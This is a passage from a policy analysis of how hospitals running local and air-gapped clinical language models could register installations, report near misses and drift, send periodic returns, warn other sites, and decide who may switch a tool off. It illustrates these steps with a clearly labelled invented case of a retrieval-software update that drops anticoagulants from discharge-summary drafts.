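| Triggers | Deaths and serious injuries involving devices; in China, also some near misses | Near misses and major loss of accuracy after an update (Joint Commission and CHAI) | A fixed definition of confirmed drift |
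| Short report | Device report forms | Version, use and a denominator (Sebin and Karaman Sebin) | The result of a rerun, and no patient identity |
| Offline route | – | – | Phone and post |
| Periodic returns | – | Counts adjusted for use within one health system (Joyce and colleagues) | Returns from every hospital, even when nothing happened |
| Analyst | Regulators assess device reports | An independent body that looks for patterns (Joint Commission and CHAI) | Comparison by fingerprint and settings |
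| Warnings | EU device makers must notify users when they correct a serious risk | A national hub (Federation of American Scientists) | A list of faulty versions that hospitals check themselves |
| Authority to stop | EU hospitals must suspend high-risk systems that present a risk, from August 2028 for AI devices | Plans to pause a tool and work without it (Joyce and colleagues) | A separate sign-off before restarting |

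### An invented incident

The following incident and its figures are invented. Forty hospitals use the same open-weight language model, each on its own server, to draft discharge summaries. On Monday 1 March, an air-gapped hospital called Hillside updates the software that retrieves patients' records for the model. The old version read every medicine chart, but the new one skips the separate chart on which Hillside's doctors prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots.

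The model drafts 50 summaries a day at Hillside, five of them for patients who take an anticoagulant. All five drafts now omit the drug. Doctors notice and correct four. The fifth patient goes home with an incomplete summary, and their GP may not renew the prescription.

Real summaries can also differ from the record in ways that are easy to miss. AHA's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) quotes a hospital leader who said of one AI summary, "That was really not what was in the record".

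### A register of installations

For each installation, a national register would list the hospital, the task, the model's fingerprint, the version of the supporting software, the date support ends and a person to call. The hospital would update its entry after every change. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a searchable inventory of their clinical AI with an accountable person for each tool, so a hospital that follows their advice would already have most of this information.

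The seller of a commercial product could check the register against its customer list. Nobody has such a list for an open-weight model, so hospitals would have to register themselves. Accreditation inspectors could compare each hospital's entry with the software on its server. The register should not be public, because a list of hospitals with faulty software would help attackers.

On 1 March, Hillside's entry in the register would show new search software and an unchanged model, neither of which suggests a fault. The register becomes useful a week later, when someone needs to find out who else has installed the update and it shows that two of the other 39 hospitals have.

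### What should trigger a report

If hospitals reported only injuries, nobody outside Hillside would hear of the fault for months. Suppose 1 in 100 patients with an incomplete summary has a clot or stroke within three months, and the risk is constant over that time. With one such patient a day, the chance that the fault has hurt anyone doesn't reach 50% until late June. The doctor who treats the clot or stroke would then have to connect it to a summary written weeks earlier.

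Near misses are much more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Evidence from Kenya also supports reporting errors before they hurt anyone. Sebin and Karaman Sebin report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 consultations at 16 primary-care clinics, and that 67 of these appeared in the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients reported no serious adverse events related to the AI. A rule that required reports only of serious injuries would have produced none from that trial, even if harmful advice was still entering the notes.

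A hospital should report drift only after confirming it, for example by finding on labelled cases that sensitivity has fallen by more than a preset margin. Weekly input tests can produce about 125 false alarms a year at each hospital, so if all 40 hospitals reported them, an analyst would have about 5,000 to read each year.

Vague definitions also help organisations avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe American carmakers that exploited unclear rules on safety defects. One denied that a fault was a safety problem and later recalled cars for it. A hospital might call a missing anticoagulant a documentation error. The rules should include examples of reportable incidents, such as a medicine missing from a draft or an urgent alert that nobody received.

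### A one-page report

Hillside's report might look like this:

| Field | Hillside's answer |
|---|---|
| Event number | Taken from Hillside's own log |
| Model fingerprint | Unchanged since approval |
| Settings | Search software 2.4, installed 1 March; previously 2.3 |
| Task | Drafting discharge summaries |
| What happened | Draft omitted apixaban, an anticoagulant; a pharmacist noticed |
| Rerun | Same omission with version 2.4; correct with 2.3 |
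| Uses since the change | 250 drafts, 25 for patients on anticoagulants |
| Action taken | Drafting suspended on 5 March |

The report contains no name, age or record number. Drug reports must show that a particular patient exists, but here the event number is enough. Hillside can use it to find the case, and the body that receives the report can use it to recognise duplicates.

Investigators can locate the fault by rerunning the request. If Hillside gives the model the stored passages from the original request, the model omits apixaban again, because those passages never mentioned the drug. If Hillside repeats the search of the same record with version 2.3, apixaban appears, so the fault is in the search software. If the report had included only the model's name, investigators would have examined the wrong product.

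Sebin and Karaman Sebin would also record how the user responded, what happened next, the patient group affected and whether the problem recurred. These details would help an analyst, but a long form discourages busy staff from reporting. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a memo that argues for a federal reporting system, recommends requiring as little information as possible while letting people submit as much as they can.

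Optional fields often stay empty. Babic and colleagues found that 73% of reports on AI devices didn't show whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. The software could fill in the fingerprint, settings and use count itself, so staff would only have to describe what happened. Hillside could also report in stages, as Wei and Heim suggest for severe incidents, with an early notice followed by the results of the investigation. Waiting for a finished rerun before making the first report would delay the warning to everyone else.

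### Reports from offline sites and regular returns

An air-gapped hospital can phone in an urgent report and send the full page by post later. Staff would only need to read out the first eight of the fingerprint's 64 characters. Eight characters have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, enough to identify one version in a register of a few thousand.

Every three months, each hospital would also report the number of uses, near misses and serious events for each version. A hospital with no incidents would still report, because otherwise the analyst couldn't tell a safe hospital from one that had stopped looking for incidents. The use counts would let the analyst compare incident rates between hospitals. Duke University's hospitals already adjust their internal counts of AI safety events for how much the AI is used, according to Joyce and colleagues.

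A high rate of incident reports could mean that a hospital has worse software or that its staff are better at reporting, so the analyst should ask the hospital before drawing a conclusion. The analyst shouldn't publish the rates as a ranking, because that would reward hospitals for reporting less.

Returns can also reveal a fault that nobody has reported. Suppose doctors normally correct the medicine list in 2% of drafts, or one a day at Hillside, and after the update Hillside's doctors correct five a day. Even if they told nobody, Hillside's return for January to March would show corrections in 4.8% of drafts, while the other hospitals would still be at 2%. The analyst would have good reason to call Hillside when the return arrived in mid-April.

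### Who should receive the reports

| Recipient | Main advantage | Main weakness for local AI |
|---|---|---|
| Device regulator | Can require a manufacturer to correct a product | Many language models fall outside device law |
| Confidential body modelled on aviation | Staff can admit mistakes without risking punishment | Can't order anyone to act |
| Patient safety organisation | Knows hospitals and already handles their reports | Sees only what hospitals choose to send |
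| Open-weight developer | May be able to correct the model | Can't see the local set-up and usually has no duty to respond |

The developer would be a poor first contact for Hillside, because nothing is wrong with the model. Hospital staff are also more likely to report to someone close to them. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency.

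In the United States, a patient safety organisation would be a practical choice to receive these reports. The federal government lists these organisations, and the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act generally keeps reports that hospitals prepare for them out of lawsuits. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend them as one route for AI reports. But hospitals can choose among many such organisations, so 40 reports of the same fault could be split among several of them.

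One contact point could solve that problem. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies and passes each to the agency responsible. An AI reporting centre could send reports of device injuries to the regulator and describe model faults to the developer without naming the hospital. The form would have to show staff who will receive each answer before they send it, because they won't trust a confidential channel that passes their names to a regulator without their knowledge.

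A new channel also needs publicity. Britain's Yellow Card scheme already accepts reports about AI devices, but many clinicians don't know that, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of evidence to a national commission on regulating health AI. Of the respondents to the commission's call for evidence, 73% disagreed that current rules were sufficient (HTN, *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation*, 2026). The 761 responses came from people and organisations that chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The commission published its final recommendations, which advise the government but are not law, on 10 September 2026 (HSSIB, *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI*, 2026).

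### Mandatory or confidential?

Advocates of confidential reporting often cite the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA, which has no power over airlines, runs it for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details from reports, and with some exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone. Wei and Heim conclude that ASRS has revealed hazards that other sources missed. But the number of reports doesn't show what share of incidents people reported or how many accidents the system prevented.

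NASA also runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it wasn't working. Confidentiality wasn't enough to persuade most companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join such a system, because developers compete with one another and are reluctant to share technical details. But hospitals have less to lose commercially from describing a missing medicine, and many already report safety problems in confidence.

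Fear keeps hospital staff from reporting incidents. An ECRI report found a "culture of blame" that discourages staff from reporting concerns and near misses, according to HIT Consultant (2026). In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in court.

The case for compulsory reporting is that organisations may otherwise not disclose incidents. American state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%, according to a study cited by Wei and Heim. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there didn't report thefts in which the criminals had also taken the key. States that removed this exemption saw 13.1% fewer complaints about breaches.

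Compulsory reporting has worked less well for drug reactions in hospitals. Swiss and Canadian hospitals report few of them despite legal duties. A company usually knows when it has discovered a data breach, but a doctor may not realise that a drug caused an injury, and a missing line in a discharge summary is easy to overlook. In another study cited by Wei and Heim, an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA, probably because they are hard to miss.

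The best arrangement would probably combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. Hospitals could be required to register their software, count its uses, and report deaths and serious injuries. An inspector can check the registration and use counts against the hospital's server, and neither requires anyone to admit a mistake. Voluntary reports of near misses would go to a body with no power to punish. Joint Commission and CHAI prefer all reporting to be voluntary because they worry that regulation could stifle innovation. That worry is reasonable when applied to investigations and penalties, but it is a weak reason to oppose counting how often a hospital uses its software.

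Wei and Heim find that systems designed both to teach and to punish are rare, because the two aims call for different rules. The near-miss body should therefore stay separate from the regulator, even if staff report to both on the same form.

### Warning hospitals that nobody tracks

Once the analyst understood the fault, they would use the register to find which hospitals to warn. Each hospital would confirm that it had received the warning and acted on it. If 37 of 40 confirmed within two days, someone could phone the other three.

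A clinic that downloaded the model without registering won't get that call. The centre could publish a list of faulty versions, with a fingerprint for each, and clinics could check their systems against it every week. The list would work like the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each security weakness in software its own number. The CVE list also inspired the Federation of American Scientists' AI incident hub. A list of 1,000 fingerprints takes up about 64 kilobytes, so a technician could carry it to an air-gapped server on a disc.

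The list would need to include supporting software as well as models, or it would miss Hillside's fault. It would also miss compressed or retrained copies of a faulty model, so hospitals should record the original model's fingerprint as well as that of the copy they run.

The website that distributes the model could display the warning too, though only people who returned to the page would see it. Professional societies and medical journals could reach others. Some clinics would still miss the warning, and nobody could calculate what share of them had without knowing how many clinics use the model.

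A corrected version has its own risks. The maintainer should sign it digitally, and one hospital could install it first and run known cases through it before the others follow. Every hospital should keep the previous version, because restoring it may be the quickest remedy if the correction fails.

### Who may switch a system off

Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that hospital technology leaders now plan how to switch off an AI tool before they launch it. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions that need an owner: overriding the tool immediately, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. Hillside could assign them as follows.

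| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Ignore or correct one draft | Any clinician |
| Suspend drafting throughout the hospital | The tool's clinical owner, or the senior manager on duty at night |
| Restart it | The clinical owner and someone who didn't install the update |
| Stop the product at every hospital | The regulator, if the product is a medical device |

*Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness*, a survey of Romanian health professionals, supports naming a clinical owner for every system. It also recommends deciding in advance which events the hospital must report to the regulator, the vendor or the patient, so staff don't have to work this out during an emergency.

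Switching off the tool also adds to doctors' work. If writing a summary by hand takes a doctor ten minutes longer, Hillside needs more than eight extra hours of doctors' time a day. Joyce and colleagues advise hospitals to prepare a backup process before launch. Without one, a manager might reasonably hesitate to suspend a tool over a single medicine missing from a summary.

A maker could build in an expiry date so that an offline product stops unless someone renews it. This would eventually remove abandoned software, but it could also shut down a working tool during a night shift. An on-screen warning several months before support ends would be safer.

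A model's parameters remain usable after its developer ends support, but there may be nobody left to correct faults or update the libraries it needs. The hospital should then name a new maintainer or set a date for retiring the system. Several hospitals could together pay a company to maintain an open-weight model, because they have the files and the licence usually allows changes. They generally can't do this with a closed commercial product unless the contract gives them the necessary files and rights when support ends.

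### What each part would catch at Hillside

| Part of the regime | Earliest warning | What it would show | Incomplete summaries sent out by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register and fingerprint | None | New search software, same model | – |
| Test with a dummy patient | 1 March, before use | Anticoagulant missing from the draft | 0 |
| Daily comparison of drafts with pharmacy records | 2 March | No drafts mention an anticoagulant | 1 |
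| Near-miss report | 5 March | A pharmacist found the drug missing | 5 |
| Quarterly return | Mid-April | Corrections at 4.8%, against 2% elsewhere | About 45 |
| Injury report | Late June or later | A patient had a clot or stroke | More than 110 |

The dummy patient would reveal the fault only if staff entered the anticoagulant on its usual chart. Hillside pasted complete records straight into the model, which bypassed the faulty search, so the test passed. Hillside also didn't compare drafts with pharmacy records. If it had, the first day would have looked suspicious, because none of the 50 drafts included an anticoagulant, which would normally happen on only about one day in 200.

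The near-miss report depends on doctors and pharmacists, who correct four drafts a day and so have 20 chances to report the problem by Friday. If they report 6% of the errors they correct, which is the median reporting rate for drug reactions, there is a 71% chance of at least one report by then. They might report fewer, since adding a missing drug takes seconds and seems to solve the problem. If they report 1%, the chance falls to 18%, and it takes about a month to reach 70%.

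In this invented case, a pharmacist reports the problem on Friday 5 March. The hospital's ordinary incident form has a box for AI, as Duke's does, so the report goes quickly to a clinician who understands the tool. The clinical owner suspends drafting that evening. Suspending the tool doesn't help patients who have already left with incomplete summaries, so staff then compare the signed summaries with pharmacy records, find the five affected patients, and call them and their GPs on Saturday.

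On Monday, Hillside reruns the case and phones the reporting centre. The analyst finds the two other hospitals with version 2.4 and asks each to test it on a dummy patient. Both drafts are correct, because those hospitals prescribe anticoagulants on the main medicine chart. On Tuesday 9 March, the centre warns all 40 hospitals not to install 2.4 if they prescribe anticoagulants on a separate chart. A corrected version arrives two weeks later, and Hillside restarts drafting once the new version passes a test with the separate chart.

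Hillside could have found the faulty update on its own, but it couldn't have known which other hospitals were about to install the update, or that the fault depended on how they arranged their medicine charts.

### The burden on small hospitals

A small hospital with three AI systems might spend half an hour on each system's quarterly return, or six hours a year in total. Register updates and a few short reports could bring the total to about nine hours. These figures are guesses, but they are consistent with the eight minutes that Swiss hospital staff needed to compile and send a typical drug report.

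Investigations are harder, because a hospital with one computer technician may not know how to rerun a case with an earlier version of the search software. The reporting centre could send someone to help, or several hospitals could share an engineer. Joyce and colleagues warn that differences in money and expertise could widen the gap between hospitals, and suggest that Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, use quality measures to encourage safety work. Exempting small hospitals would save them time, but it would leave out places where a fault may go unnoticed longest.

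The centre also has to give hospitals something in return for their reports. Some railway companies left their confidential reporting system because they saw no benefit. If Hillside gets a call back within a day and learns whether other hospitals have the same problem, its staff have a reason to report the next one.

### Legal exposure and duplicate reports

A hospital may fear that a frank report will help a patient sue it. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants doctors, developers and health-care organisations each to answer for their own part in preventing harm. That would be fairer than blaming the doctor who signed the summary, but it would also give the hospital and the software's maker more reason not to report problems.

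Joyce and colleagues suggest legal protections for organisations that share safety information. These should cover the report and the analyst's advice but not the patient's chart or the AI's log, because a hospital could otherwise hide evidence by attaching it to an incident report. The hospital should still have to tell the patient what happened. Wei and Heim note that companies sometimes keep fewer records because they fear lawsuits, so a regime that protects reports should also require hospitals to keep logs.

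Duplicate reporting duties could also overwhelm hospitals. In the United States, 22 federal agencies had at least 45 separate requirements between them for reporting cybersecurity incidents. A hospital should be able to fill in one form and let the reporting centre send the relevant parts to everyone who needs them.

The centre will still receive several reports of some events. At Hillside, the pharmacist, a GP and the maker of the search software might each send one. A shared event number would let the analyst count the event once, but they should keep all three reports because each may contain different facts. In the study of wildlife collisions, air traffic staff submitted 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

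### Would a little telemetry be safer?

A critic could argue that phone calls and paper returns are an awkward substitute for a simple data link. Hospitals could protect privacy by sending only a few numbers each night, such as the model fingerprint, the software version, and the counts of uses, errors and corrections. A data diode could let this message out while physically preventing anything from coming in.

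Nightly telemetry would have helped at Hillside. Doctors there normally correct one medicine list a day, so the first three messages after the update would have shown a total of about 15 corrections instead of 3. The centre could have called on Thursday 4 March, a day before the pharmacist's report. If nobody had reported the problem, telemetry would have revealed it about six weeks before the quarterly return would have.

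The diode on the link keeps attackers from sending commands into the hospital, but faulty or malicious software inside could still send patient data out. A small hospital's daily counts might also reveal something about a patient. The vendor may later ask for more fields, and each addition could seem harmless by itself. A fixed message format controlled by the hospital, with a separate program checking each message before it is sent, would reduce these risks but not remove them.

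Telemetry would also miss errors that doctors don't correct. If everyone at Hillside had signed the drafts unread, corrections would have fallen and the nightly figures would have looked better.

On balance, a hospital that can send a few counts without exposing patients is safer with limited telemetry than with none, and should be free to use it. Making telemetry compulsory would exclude hospitals whose rules or security needs forbid any connection, but these hospitals can print the same numbers and post them. If Hillside had posted a sheet every Friday for the first month after an update, the first would have reached the centre by about 9 March, five weeks before the quarterly return.
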